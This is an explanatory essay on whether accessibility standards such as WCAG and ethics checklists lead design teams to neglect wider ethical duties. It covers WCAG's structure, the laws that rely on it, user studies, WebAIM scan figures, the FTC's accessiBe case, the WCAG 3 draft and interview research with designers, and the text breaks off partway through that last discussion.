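# Accessibility Standards and Compliance Checklists as Substitutes for Wider Ethics in Technology Design Teams

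## What are accessibility standards and ethics checklists, and when does one stand in for ethics?

Digital accessibility is the practice of building websites, apps and documents so that disabled people can use them. Design teams mostly encounter it as a written requirement. The best known is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's technical standards body. Teams encounter other ethical concerns in a similar form. They may have to complete a privacy assessment before handling personal data, or an ethics checklist before releasing an AI system. An ethics checklist is a fixed list of questions or actions meant to make people consider ethical issues.

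Critics of these standards and checklists worry that a team that passes its accessibility check may regard its ethical work as done and never ask whether its product collects too much data, or whom else it might hurt. Substitution here means treating compliance with one standard or checklist as if it settled all of a team's ethical responsibility. Defenders reply that teams carry out narrow, enforceable requirements but tend not to act on broad aspirations. They add that a designer who has learned to think about blind users may go on to think about other people the product leaves out. Both sides make claims about behaviour, so evidence could in principle settle the disagreement.

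### How WCAG works

A working group in W3C's Web Accessibility Initiative writes WCAG, which is organized in layers. The top layer has four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robust content works with assistive technology such as screen readers, which read pages aloud. The next layer has thirteen guidelines, which divide the principles into broad goals. Under the guidelines are the success criteria that teams test their products against, and the current version has 86 of them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes the criteria as testable statements that are not specific to any technology. W3C publishes separate advice on how to meet them.

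Success Criterion 2.1.1, for example, belongs to the "operable" principle and requires that people can use every function from a keyboard, except for a few, such as freehand drawing, that depend on the path of the user's hand movement. A tester can check this by trying each function without a mouse.

W3C assigns each criterion a level, from A, which covers the most basic barriers, through AA to AAA, the most demanding. For ordinary text, AA requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against the background, and AAA requires 7 to 1. Conformance at AA means satisfying all 55 A and AA criteria, and a page that fails any one of them does not conform. W3C advises against requiring AAA across whole sites because some content cannot meet it. A page that conforms can still be unusable for the people it is meant to serve.

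The current version, WCAG 2.2, added nine criteria to version 2.1 and removed one. W3C issued it on 5 October 2023 and updated it on 12 December 2024, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*, an entry in a software-quality reference. ISO adopted the 2023 text as an international standard in 2025, and W3C is working to update the ISO edition, van der Hiel wrote in W3C's announcement.

### Which laws rely on it

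Lawmakers are slow to adopt the new versions of WCAG that W3C publishes. The accessibility vendor Accesstive points out that three versions are active in law at once. The table lists the main American and European cases as of late 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Version and level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 (US) | Federal agencies | WCAG 2.0 AA | In force |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title II rule (US) | State and local governments | WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts |
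| Section 504 health rule (US) | Recipients of federal health department funds | WCAG 2.1 AA | 11 May 2027 with 15 or more employees; 10 May 2028 with fewer |
| Web Accessibility Directive (EU) | Public bodies | WCAG 2.1 AA, moving to 2.2 AA | In force |
| European Accessibility Act (EU) | Sellers of certain consumer products and services, such as online shops and banks | WCAG 2.2 AA, once the new European standard takes legal effect | In force since 28 June 2025 |

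Many older guides give American compliance dates that are a year too early. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) took effect on 20 April 2026, four days before large local governments would have had to comply. The department had concluded that it overestimated the staff and technology available to those governments. Its planning guide for officials, *State and Local Governments* (2026), gives the new dates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) postponed its own rule on 7 May, also four days before the deadline. No regulation names a WCAG version for American businesses outside these rules, though courts refer to WCAG 2.1 AA.

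The dates may move again, since the Department of Justice also plans to reconsider the substance of its rule. Both departments insist that a town must already make its online services accessible to disabled residents, whatever the deadline for WCAG. The standard specifies a duty that already existed. During the dispute over the delay, an association of schools that wanted more time warned that tight deadlines could push districts into "rapid, procedural box-checking" at the expense of thoughtful work, though nobody had measured this effect. Accessibility organisations opposed the delay and argued that even complex learning software can be made accessible when its makers consider accessibility from the start.

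European law applies WCAG through a technical standard called EN 301 549. Luken (2026) reported in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!* that the new version, 4.1.1, came out on 2 September 2026, and Ireland's National Disability Authority describes WCAG 2.2 AA as its baseline. As of that month, the European Commission still had to check the text and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it has done so, meeting the standard will demonstrate compliance with both European laws, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*. The standard will then stand in for the legal duty of accessibility, but not for any other duty.

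Regulators seem to want testable standards before they act. According to notes from a Nordic Accessibility Community Group meeting (2026), the Danish authority was monitoring 86 websites, 16 products and 26 companies under the European Accessibility Act, but planned no active enforcement until the harmonised standards were in place. This is slight evidence, since it comes from one set of minutes about one regulator, but it fits the argument by defenders of standards that a duty without testable terms is hard to enforce.

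### How the standard enters a company

Companies also have their own accessibility policies and records, in addition to the law. *Case Study*, by Horton, describes AllTogether, an invented company that makes project-planning software. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, uses the case to teach its code of ethics. AllTogether's policy requires all web and mobile products to conform to WCAG, and staff must follow company policy as a condition of employment. The compliance office also lists nonconformance on its risk register, a record of what could harm the company's finances or reputation.

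AllTogether's designers replace a visible edit button with a pencil icon that appears only when the pointer hovers over an item. Testers find that nobody can reach the icon from a keyboard, which fails WCAG Success Criterion 2.1.1 and shuts out blind users, among others. Leaders ask, "How many blind people use our product, anyway?" After consulting the compliance office, they decide that customers can make arrangements for their own affected employees, and they release the product on schedule. The product owner and the accessibility team set up a support address and record the defect in the Accessibility Conformance Report, a public statement of where the product meets or fails WCAG. Complaints follow, some customers return to the old version, and the company pays more than an accessible design would have cost.

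The policy requires conformance with WCAG, but the register lists nonconformance as a risk, which managers can decide to accept. AllTogether's leaders knew they had failed the standard, so this was not substitution as defined above. They used the procedures around the standard to turn the exclusion of people into a question of cost.

Horton gives the company some credit for honesty in disclosing the defect, but faults its leaders under the ACM principles on avoiding harm and discrimination. The first principle she applies to the product team is the one on knowing and respecting existing rules. If the designers had followed WCAG from the beginning, they would not have spent time on an inaccessible feature. More attention to the standard would have helped the disabled users in this story.

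The testers also noticed that people with cognitive disabilities might never find the hidden icon. The accessibility team planned to report this under Visible Controls, a criterion it expected in the next version of WCAG, but W3C dropped the criterion before finishing WCAG 2.2. A company that records only failures of named criteria could not then have recorded the problem under Visible Controls, even though its own testers had seen it.

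### Other instruments, and how they differ

Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first write an impact assessment. In it, the organisation describes the plan, judges whether it is necessary, and lists the risks and remedies. Fairness checklists serve a similar purpose for AI systems, with prompts such as whether the team has compared error rates across groups of people. Documentation forms record what a later user needs to know. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave engineers a datasheet with sections on the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and suitable uses. A model card records similar information about a trained AI model. When the product is an AI system, the industry counts privacy assessments, fairness checklists and documentation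 forms as part of responsible AI.

People often call standards, audits and codes of ethics "checklists", but they differ in ways that matter for the argument. A standard sets a result that the product must reach and lets the team choose the method. A checklist sets questions or actions, and a team can complete it without reaching any particular result. In an audit, somebody compares a product or an organisation with stated criteria and reports what they found. A code of ethics sets out how members of a profession should behave, often with little enforcement. The International Council of Design's *Professional Code of Conduct for Designers* describes itself as aspirational and leaves enforcement to the council's member organisations.

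Teams often convert standards into checklists. W3C's draft *User Experience (UX) Designer Responsibilities in Accessibility Roles and Responsibilities Mapping (ARRM)* turns fifteen success criteria, or parts of them, into starter tasks for UX designers, who plan how users move through a product. The task under 2.1.1 is to plan how controls behave on hover and on keyboard focus, which AllTogether's designers neglected. Another task concerns forms that involve legal or financial data, where users need a way to prevent and correct errors. None of the fifteen concerns whether the form should collect the data at all. An accessibility list has no reason to cover that question, but a designer who treated the list as their whole responsibility would never consider it.

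### Buwert's argument about the feeling of being ethical

*Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations*, by the design educator Peter Buwert, suggests why someone might mistake a list for the whole of ethics. Buwert read fourteen codes of ethics from design organisations and found forty-one themes that appear in at least two of them. All fourteen protect clients' confidentiality, while six mention human rights or unfair discrimination. He warns against reading these counts as a ranking of what designers value, since a code's writers may leave out what they think is obvious.

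Buwert's argument starts from the design theorist Clive Dilnot, who held that professional rules define certain parts of practice as ethical and so allow people to treat everything else as free of ethics. Buwert warns that practitioners who rely on a code get less practice in working through situations themselves, so they may be unable to resolve, or even recognize, situations the code does not cover. The code then acts as an anaesthetic, "offering the aesthetic sensation of ethicality" while it dulls real sensitivity. By "aesthetic" he means something felt, in this case the practitioner's feeling of being good because they have obeyed the code.

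The other danger is that people read a gap in the code as permission. If a studio uses unpaid interns and its code has an article on fair pay, one would expect the studio to start paying them. Without that article, the owner may carry on with a clear conscience. Even with it, the owner can decide that interns aren't covered because they are not yet designers. Buwert compares this to a friend's small child who, warned not to touch a hot oven door, brought his tongue to within millimetres of the glass.

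Buwert's argument is conceptual. He describes what codes can or may do, and he observed no designers. Chivukula, Watkins and colleagues repeat his point for UX work in *Dimensions of UX Practice that Shape Ethical Awareness*, but they add that it is unclear how often practitioners invoke codes in daily practice. Their eleven interviews did not compare people who follow a code with people who do not, so the paper adds no independent support for his point. Buwert's conclusions are milder than his metaphor. He thinks codes still have a use, for instance to support a designer who wants to refuse a client's demand, and he observes that most design organisations have too little authority to make designers follow their codes.

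It is uncertain whether the argument carries over to WCAG. A code of ethics is presented as the ethics of a profession, while WCAG covers only accessibility, so a designer is less likely to mistake it for all of ethics. But products can be tested against WCAG, and the law often backs it, so passing may make designers feel more strongly that they have finished than following a code that nobody checks.

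### The charge as three testable claims

The concept of ethical sensitivity helps identify what might go wrong. Boyd defines it as people's propensity to notice, analyse and act on the socially important aspects of their work. Boyd and Katie Shilton, who reviewed 108 studies in a 2021 paper, divide it into three parts. Recognition is noticing an ethical problem. Particularization is understanding the problem in its setting, including who is affected, what caused it and what options exist. Judgment is deciding what to do. AllTogether's testers managed recognition and much of particularization, but the company failed at judgment.

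The charge that standards and checklists substitute for wider ethics combines three claims, about a team's attention, its sense of responsibility and its reputation. Testing each claim requires comparing what the team did with what it would have done without the standard or checklist. Many teams ignore privacy, so if a team with an accessibility standard ignores it too, the standard may not be the cause. In that case, removing the standard would leave disabled users worse off without improving privacy.

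The claim about attention is that an instrument narrows what people notice. If it is right, people will fail at recognition because they look for what is on the list, and sometimes at particularization because they can use a ready-made item without asking who is affected in this case. A researcher could test the claim by giving similar teams the same product plan, with ethical problems hidden in it both inside and outside the instrument's scope, and letting half the teams use the instrument. The claim would gain support if those teams found fewer of the outside problems than the other teams did, and lose support if they found as many or more. Finding more of the problems on the list would prove little either way, since the list is meant to help people find them.

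Boyd had engineers think aloud as they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition, some with a datasheet and some without. Those with the datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to work out what the issues meant. This result counts against the idea that datasheets narrow the ethical issues engineers notice. But a datasheet describes data and has no pass mark, so the result is weaker evidence about standards that teams either meet or fail.

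The claim about felt responsibility is that people who complete an instrument, such as an accessibility checklist, still notice further problems but judge that they have already done their part. Psychologists study a related effect called moral licensing, in which one good deed makes people feel freer to neglect another. To test the claim, researchers could have some participants complete an accessibility check and others do a dull task of the same length, to rule out tiredness, and then show everyone the same privacy problem. The claim would be supported if the first group recognised the problem as often as the second but did less about it. Equal or greater effort from the first group would count against it. Interviews in which designers say "we passed the review, so we're fine" are suggestive, but those designers might have found another excuse without the review.

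People's motives probably matter here. *An examination of three ethical perspectives on IT practitioners' intentions* (Mäkipää and Naarmala, 2024) collected the reasons practitioners gave for working on accessibility from seven earlier studies with 1,925 respondents. Some cited the law, company policy or a client's demand, and others a personal belief in equal access. Someone who acts only because of a policy has no reason to do more once it is satisfied, whereas someone who believes in equality still has a reason to work on the next problem. The discharge effect, if it exists, should therefore be stronger among people motivated by outside requirements. The review cannot test this because it has no data on how the respondents treated other values.

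The claim about reputation is that an organisation adopts an instrument to signal ethics to customers, regulators or the press. Its staff may notice a problem, understand it and recommend the right course, and still be overruled, because the failure lies in the judgment of those who decide for the organisation. Outsiders then fail to recognise the problem because the certificate reassures them. Legal scholars and sociologists call a related pattern symbolic compliance, where policies signal obedience to a rule without necessarily serving its purpose. Codes of ethics raise a similar suspicion. *With great power comes great responsibility*, a paper on codes from leading design organisations, argues that they are a form of industry self-regulation, and Buwert lists protecting a profession's reputation among their ordinary functions.

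To confirm the claim, a study would have to show that outsiders trust an organisation more on matters the standard or checklist does not cover, and that the organisation's conduct on those matters is no better than it would otherwise have been. Evidence that outsiders take an accessibility statement to cover only accessibility would count against the claim. Comparing firms that adopted a standard with firms that did not is a poor test, because careful firms may be more likely to adopt one.

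The American deadlines allow a better comparison. From April 2027, towns with 50,000 or more residents must meet WCAG 2.1 AA, while smaller towns have another year. During that year, researchers could compare towns just above and just below the threshold on measures such as privacy complaints and how far residents trust the town with their data. Population determines which deadline applies, so any difference would be hard to attribute to the kind of town that chooses to comply. The comparison would be weaker if smaller towns prepared early, and another postponement would prevent it.

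## Does meeting the accessibility standard make a product accessible?

Towns that meet the American deadlines will have websites that conform to WCAG 2.1 AA, but disabled residents may still find it hard to pay a bill or book an appointment on them. This matters to the criticism of checklists because a team that treats conformance as the whole of ethics may have misjudged even accessibility, the one value it considered.

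The prevailing view among specialists is that conformance to the standard at level AA indicates overall accessibility and the removal of significant barriers, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* in its 2025 action against the software company accessiBe. Research with disabled users gives some reason to doubt this, though much of it is old.

### What a contrast test measures

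WCAG's criterion on text contrast comes down to arithmetic. A tester first finds the relative luminance of the text and of its background, a number that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white and reflects how much light each colour gives off. The contrast ratio is then

ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21, which is the highest possible ratio, and two identical colours give 1.

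The grey #767676 has a luminance of about 0.1812. Its contrast ratio against a white background is 1.05 / 0.2312, or 4.54, which passes the AA threshold of 4.5 for normal-sized text. The next lighter grey, #777777, looks the same to most people, but its luminance is about 0.1845 and its ratio is 4.48, so it fails.

For a time, even the testing tools gave different results for the gray #777777. A page called *Web Accessibility Training* lists five that passed it, because they rounded its contrast ratio of 4.48 up to the required 4.5, and two that failed it. In October 2016, the working group behind WCAG agreed that testers may not round the ratio.

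Anyone who measures the contrast between the same two colours gets the same result. A designer can run the test before anyone writes code, and a buyer or a court can repeat it later. The test also catches mistakes that a team didn't consciously make. According to okmiku's *The 4.5:1 rule explained*, the default blue in Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, has a contrast ratio of only 3.68:1 on white, so a team that accepts the default for ordinary text fails the 4.5:1 requirement.

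WCAG's contrast formula uses only the colours of the text and its background. The threshold is different for large text, but otherwise the result does not depend on how thick the letters are or how clear the sentence is. A refund policy that nobody can understand passes if it is in black on white. A blind customer who uses a screen reader gets no benefit from contrast and depends on other criteria.

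### What blind users ran into

*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) compared WCAG 2.0 with the experience of 32 blind people who used screen readers. For each of 16 websites, ten of them attempted tasks such as finding out about council tax or booking concert tickets. They described what they were doing as they went and rated every problem from cosmetic to catastrophic. The researchers then looked for a WCAG success criterion that clearly addressed each problem and checked whether the page satisfied it.

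The participants encountered 1,383 problems, and WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4% of them. Most of the covered problems arose because the site had failed the relevant criterion, but about 116 occurred on pages that satisfied it. These made up 8.4% of all problems and 16.7% of the covered ones. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 16.7% as a share of websites.

Some of the 116 came from videos. Level A allows a site to provide a written description of what happens on screen. Several sites had done so, but the blind participants wanted a spoken description that played along with the video. Others came from links. In 117 cases, participants had trouble working out where a link led, and in 41 of those the page satisfied the criterion on link purpose.

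The largest group of problems outside WCAG concerned information that was not where people expected it. On the Automobile Association's website, for example, participants looking for driving tips eventually found them under "Learn to Drive", which they thought was an odd place. There were 187 problems of this general kind. Slow pages and broken links also fell outside the standard.

The accessibility specialist Andrew Kirkpatrick doubted that these were accessibility problems in a message in the *E-mail List Archives* (2012) of WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University. He agreed that the problems were real but was not convinced that an accessibility standard needed to cover them. A broken link, for example, stops everyone. Power and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They pointed to earlier research in which blind people rated the problems they shared with sighted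 people as more severe, and they noted that WCAG already covers some general usability matters, such as helping users to identify errors.

The problems count as accessibility failures if accessibility means that disabled people can use the site, but many of them do not if it means that disabled people face no obstacles that others don't. W3C has never promised that disabled people will be able to use a conforming site. It warns in WCAG 2 that even content conforming at AAA will not be accessible to people with every type or degree of disability, particularly in the cognitive, language and learning areas. A team that reads conformance as proof of usability therefore claims more for the standard than W3C does.

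The study is much weaker evidence on whether conformance helps. Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not, and they concluded that conformance does not necessarily mean fewer problems. Yet their counts suggest some benefit. The four sites that conformed at any level averaged 63 problems, compared with 94 for the twelve that failed. Three of the twelve had missed Level A through a single error, and moving them to the conforming group changes the averages to 59 and 108. Users also encountered more problems per user on sites that violated more criteria (a correlation of 0.54, excluding one outlier).

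These results don't isolate the effect of the standard, because the sites that failed it included large, complicated commercial ones such as Ticketmaster and Ford. The researchers could find only one site that met AA and one that met AAA. Participants still encountered 51 problems on the AAA site and rated six of them catastrophic.

The 50.4% figure should not be applied to the current standard, because WCAG has grown from 61 criteria to 86 since version 2.0. Version 2.1 added a criterion on status messages so that a screen reader can announce, for instance, that an item has been added to the shopping basket. Lack of feedback was a common complaint in the study. Version 2.2 limits how much a site may require people to remember when they log in, which helps some people with cognitive disabilities. None of the additions deals with information that is on a page where users don't expect it.

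Later studies are few, and their findings don't all agree. Gupta (2022), in *How Organizational Structures Produce Inaccessible Technology at a Hybrid Company*, reviews studies in which WCAG covered less than half of the issues that disabled users raised. She also cites work by Calvo and colleagues in which only 6% of the issues that accessibility experts identified fell outside WCAG 2.0 AA. The results may differ because users report whatever gets in their way, while experts who learned accessibility through WCAG may notice mainly what it describes. That would be a small example of a standard narrowing attention, although the experts may also have left out ordinary usability problems on purpose.

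Gupta also cites criticism that WCAG 2.0 lacks comprehensive standards for cognitively disabled and deaf users. The 2012 study could not have revealed those gaps because it recruited only blind participants. People with cognitive disabilities, for example, might never have found AllTogether's hidden pencil icon.

### How many sites meet the minimum

Every year WebAIM runs the automated tool WAVE on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WAVE examines each page after its scripts have run, as a visitor's browser would show it. WebAIM (2025) counts a barrier as an error only if it has a notable effect on users and is very likely to be a WCAG 2.2 failure at Level A or AA.

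The latest scan, from February 2026, found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, 2026). The share of home pages with at least one detected failure fell from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026 (Ott, *This still not for everyone*, 2026). The most common failure is low contrast, which can be checked by calculation. It affected 79.1% of pages in 2025 and 83.9% in 2026 (*The WebAIM report says accessibility is getting worse*).

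Defenders of the standard see the critics' worry as less pressing in light of these figures, because a team that has never met the standard cannot treat meeting it as enough. Nearly all popular home pages fail on errors that software can find in seconds. In the 2012 study too, WCAG covered about 42% of the problems, but developers had not fixed them. Better compliance would have removed at least some of those problems.

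A weakness of that reply is that substitution depends on what a team believes about its product, and a team can feel finished after a partial fix or a favourable report from a tool. Power and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 30% of websites that claimed some level of conformance to the first version of WCAG had overstated it.

Legal duties may help. In 2025, home pages under the .gov domain, which American governments use, averaged 19.6 errors, while shopping sites averaged 71.2. Federal agencies have had to follow WCAG for years. But shopping pages are also full of pictures, filters and advertising, so the difference cannot be due to the law alone.

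The decline in 2026 followed rapid growth in page size. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026) gives an average of 1,437 elements per page, such as images, links and blocks of text. WebAIM's figure for 2025 was 1,257, so the average rose 14% in one year. The article gives the one-year increase as 22.5%, but that is the increase since 2024. As a share of page elements, errors fell from 4.1% to 3.9%, though WebAIM cautions that extra code can make this percentage misleadingly low. Users still encounter more errors per page than before.

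Some commentators blame AI. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Cutmore, 2026) mentions a growing reliance on automation and AI. According to *The WebAIM report says accessibility is getting worse*, WebAIM thinks "vibe coding", or describing a program to an AI and using the code it produces with little review, is having an effect. This is plausible, since people who don't read the code are unlikely to notice a missing label. But a scan of finished pages does not show who or what wrote them. Errors per page also fell by about 10% between the 2024 and 2025 scans, when many developers were already using AI tools. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare pages whose origin they knew.

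In 2025, home pages that used common cookie-consent software had notably fewer accessibility errors than average (36.8 for those with OneTrust, one of the leading products). Pages with FingerprintJS, which recognises visitors by their browsers' characteristics, averaged 80.7 errors. WebAIM thinks this may point to a relationship between privacy and accessibility practices. If attention to accessibility regularly displaced attention to privacy, one would expect the opposite pattern.

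This is only a correlation, and companies with large legal departments may buy more compliance software of every kind. Having a consent tool also doesn't prove that a company cares about privacy, and the tool can make a site harder to use. A reader who builds assistive tools commented under WebAIM's 2026 post that some people need 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer and click a button, and that consent pop-ups make them do this on almost every new site.

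### What automated tests can detect

WebAIM states that a page without detected errors is not necessarily accessible or conformant, so the rate of conformance must be lower than the share of pages that pass its scan. The scan also covers only home pages. HTTP Archive (2025) runs a larger survey that includes secondary pages and uses a different testing engine, but it also relies on automated tests.

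How much such tests miss depends on the tool and the counting method. Gupta reports that many large-scale evaluations cover only about half of the WCAG 2.0 guidelines, and that the tools often raise false alarms and overlook real failures. Software does well on criteria that can be checked by looking for certain code or doing a calculation. It can detect that an image has no alternative text, the written description that a screen reader reads aloud. Deciding whether a description is right requires knowing what the picture shows and why it is on the page. WebAIM's scan flagged suspicious descriptions, such as file names or the word "image", on 13.4% of the images that had any alternative text, but it would not catch a fluent description that was false.

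Human testers are less consistent than the phrase "testable statement" suggests. Power and colleagues describe an experiment by Brajnik and others with 22 expert and 27 non-expert evaluators. For half of the success criteria, the evaluators did not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. Among the experts, 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms, and they missed 32% of the true problems. Unlike the contrast criterion, many criteria require judgement, so a finding that a site conforms depends partly on who examined it.

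### The accessiBe case

Manual testing is slow and expensive, which creates a market for products advertised as achieving conformance without it. From 2019 accessiBe sold a plug-in called accessWidget, which website owners install by adding one line of code. Such products are called overlays because they adjust a page while someone is visiting it, without changing its underlying code.

According to the FTC, accessiBe promised that a panel of display settings, such as fonts and colour contrast, would immediately meet 30% of WCAG's requirements. An AI process would handle the other 70% within 48 hours, including keyboard navigation and image descriptions. The software would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. Most customers bought the standard plan, which cost $490 a year for a site of under 1,000 pages.

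The FTC alleged that many websites with the plug-in still failed WCAG at level A or AA. On some, keyboard users got stuck in a search box or could not change the month in a reservation form. A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. One restaurant's picture of lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate had the description "cooked food on green ceramic plate". When accessiBe's staff tested sites by hand, they found errors on nearly all of them.

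The other part of the complaint concerned advertising. AccessiBe had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews. It paid $1,900 for one on Webdesigner Depot and approved the article before publication. The FTC alleged that accessiBe or people acting for it sometimes asked publishers not to mention the payment.

The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made the order final on 21 April. The company had to pay $1 million, which the agency may use for refunds. AccessiBe may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website compliant with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has reliable evidence. It must also disclose its ties to reviewers and tell buyers before they pay that the plug-in does not fix pages on outside domains, such as a separate checkout, unless those domains also use the plug-in. In the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*,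 the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

AccessiBe has defended its record by saying that no customer ever lost a court case because the plug-in failed to support a site's accessibility. This is weak evidence of how many customers were sued, since a company that settles has not lost in court. More recently, accessiBe has marketed itself as "a true accessibility partner, not a compliance checkbox".

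Critics of standards can point out that accessiBe sold compliance as something a business could buy in minutes and stop thinking about. The FTC (2025), replying to public comments on the settlement, acknowledged one from the firm Accessible Web about well-meaning website owners who install an ineffective product and so put off more effective work. In that situation, the purchase displaces work on accessibility itself, before the question of other values arises. But the case does not show how often this happened or what the owners would otherwise have done, and some might have done nothing.

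The case also supports the standard's defenders. The sites in the complaint failed the standard, so their faults do not show that conformance is worthless. The FTC could challenge accessiBe's advertising because WCAG gave the word "compliant" a meaning that testers could check. If the company had promised only to make websites more welcoming to disabled people, the FTC would have found it much harder to show that the claim was false.

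### What WCAG 3 would change

W3C is working on a successor, WCAG 3, that would address some of these weaknesses. W3C (2026) published the latest draft on 10 September. It would apply to apps and other tools as well as web content, and is meant to cover more of the needs of people with cognitive disabilities. The *WCAG 3 Introduction* says that the standard will not be finished for a few years and that WCAG 2 will remain valid for several years after that. In the meantime, W3C advises teams to meet WCAG 2.2.

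The draft would replace levels A, AA and AAA with a single level of conformance, which a product reaches by meeting every core requirement. Each core requirement would carry a tag showing whether failure can cause a disabled person physical harm, create an unreasonable risk, block them or slow them down. Organisations could report progress in six tiers. The first covers only requirements about physical harm and risk, the third is full conformance, and the top three go beyond it. An earlier draft from March 2026 used bronze, silver and gold levels (ADA Compliance Pros, 2026), and the model may well change again.

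The "risk" tag includes financial, medical, legal, privacy and security risks. A team working through the first tier would therefore have to think about privacy, but only where an accessibility failure exposes a disabled person to more risk. The standard would still not cover whether the product collects too much data from everybody.

Organisations could also earn credit towards the upper tiers by making "assertions", which are formal public statements about their procedures. One assertion in the draft says that the organisation has tested its transcripts with people who need them and made changes to fix or mitigate the problems they found. This would reward teams for the kind of testing that exposed so many problems in 2012.

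However, assertions are harder to check than success criteria. In its March explainer, W3C (2026) notes that independent testers cannot verify the work behind an assertion, and it would not require organisations to publish supporting documents. A company that mainly wanted a good reputation could therefore find assertions attractive. As a safeguard, W3C lets assertions add to the core requirements but not replace them. It has not yet decided how many assertions an organisation would need for each of the upper tiers.

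## Do designers and engineers treat one value as their whole ethical responsibility?

The gaps in WCAG would matter less if teams treated accessibility as one duty among several, but critics suspect that many do not. The clearest evidence for this suspicion would be practitioners who say a product is ethical because it passed a check, or who notice another problem and leave it alone for that reason. Researchers who have interviewed and observed practitioners report nobody who said this outright. They do describe some who explain ethics by naming a law, and more who think ethical problems are somebody else's responsibility.

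None of this research was designed to measure whether standards substitute for wider ethics. Most of it consists of interviews with one or two dozen people, who answered open questions about ethics or described past projects. Such interviews can show whether people mention a standard unprompted when discussing ethics, but not whether the standard changed what they did.

### What designers mean by ethics

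Four studies cover design and related work. *Ethical Mediation in UX Practice* (Gray and Chivukula, 2019) describes three UX practitioners whom researchers watched at work for seven to ten hours each and then interviewed. Chivukula and colleagues (2020) draw on interviews with eleven UX practitioners in North America. *Identity Claims that Underlie Ethical Awareness and Action* (Chivukula, Hasib and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with twelve people in a wider range of jobs, including software engineers and two executives. *Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice* (Dindler, Krogh and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven designers at Danish consultancies. All four research teams let the participants define ethics.

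The four papers describe fewer people than they seem to. The three practitioners in the 2019 paper match three of the eleven in the 2020 paper in experience, education and type of employer, though their pseudonyms differ. The 2020 paper also says that its data partly overlap with those of an earlier study. John in the 2019 paper is probably Reece in the 2020 paper.

| Study | Accessibility | Law and policy |
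|---|---|---|
| Gray and Chivukula | No mention | One practitioner blurs ethics with legal risk |
| Chivukula and colleagues, 2020 | No mention | One practitioner describes a goal of avoiding lawsuits |
| Chivukula and colleagues, 2021 | Comes up as staff training and badges | Following policy is one of eight ways in which people describe their role |
| Dindler and colleagues | Comes up as one issue related to ethics | Designers use data protection law to explain what ethics is |

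None of the roughly 34 people in these studies equated ethics with accessibility. If designers commonly thought of WCAG as the whole of ethics, at least a few of them would probably have said so. This is only weak evidence that the view is uncommon, because the interviewers did not ask about accessibility in particular and some participants may never have worked to an accessibility standard.

The Danish designers came closest to equating ethics with a law. Most often they described ethics as responsibility for what they put into the world, but they found it hard to be more precise. One compared ethics to "a wet bar of soap". They explained themselves with more concrete things, such as the United Nations' sustainable development goals, inclusion, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Dindler and colleagues found that the designers used these both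 as standards for their own work and "as a way of defining the very idea of ethics".

The Danish designers did not treat the GDPR as the boundary of ethics. It seems to have served them as a familiar example, and they worried about much that it does not cover. Some refused to work for tobacco companies or arms manufacturers. One described her firm's hesitation over a betting company, whose product might make people addicted, and thought that ethics had a lot to do with whether designers steer people towards buying things. Interviewees often held more than one idea of ethics at once.

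None of the eleven participants had a formal procedure for ethics at work, so the study cannot show how completing one affects people. Designers instead talked problems over with colleagues as they arose, and one said that decisions came down to "our own gut feeling". They also settled many questions alone while building the product, and their colleagues never heard about them. The realistic alternative to a checklist may therefore be a mixture of conversation and private choices, which falls well short of a team discussion of everyone the product affects. Designers may usually give ethics even less thought than the study suggests, because the researchers had asked participants to bring examples of projects in which ethics had been prominent.

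### Narrow jobs without a checklist

Martha, one of the three practitioners in the 2019 study, most closely fits the critics' picture of a designer with one value. She worked for a company that sells tools for managing and securing computer networks. While the researchers watched, her team simplified the screens on which customers set up a network and helped build a shared library of interface parts. Gray and Chivukula concluded that the requirements of the network setup project left no room for values except usability and efficiency. Martha felt unable to address the wider social effects of her work.

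The researchers mention no standard or ethics checklist that had narrowed Martha's view. Product managers chose the features by weighing costs against benefits, and her team judged a design mainly by whether users could finish their task. A designer can apparently end up considering only one or two values because the company asks for nothing else. Martha may also have had wider concerns but few occasions to show them during nine and a half hours of work on network products.

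John, a strategist and interaction designer at an agency, often treated ethical and legal questions as the same thing. On a school-management tool, he said the security and privacy of students' information was "twenty-five percent of what we do", and the aim was to be "legally protected". His main concern was the contract and what the client would pay for. In the 2020 interviews, Reece, who is probably John, said his organisation thought less about protecting users than about how to "save our butts and not get sued".

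In another project, a client hired John's agency to support the chat function on a recruitment website. The team discovered that the company could read what users typed before they submitted it, and had not disclosed this. John was uncomfortable and frustrated, and considered this "gray territory", but he did not pursue it because the contract did not cover that part of the service.

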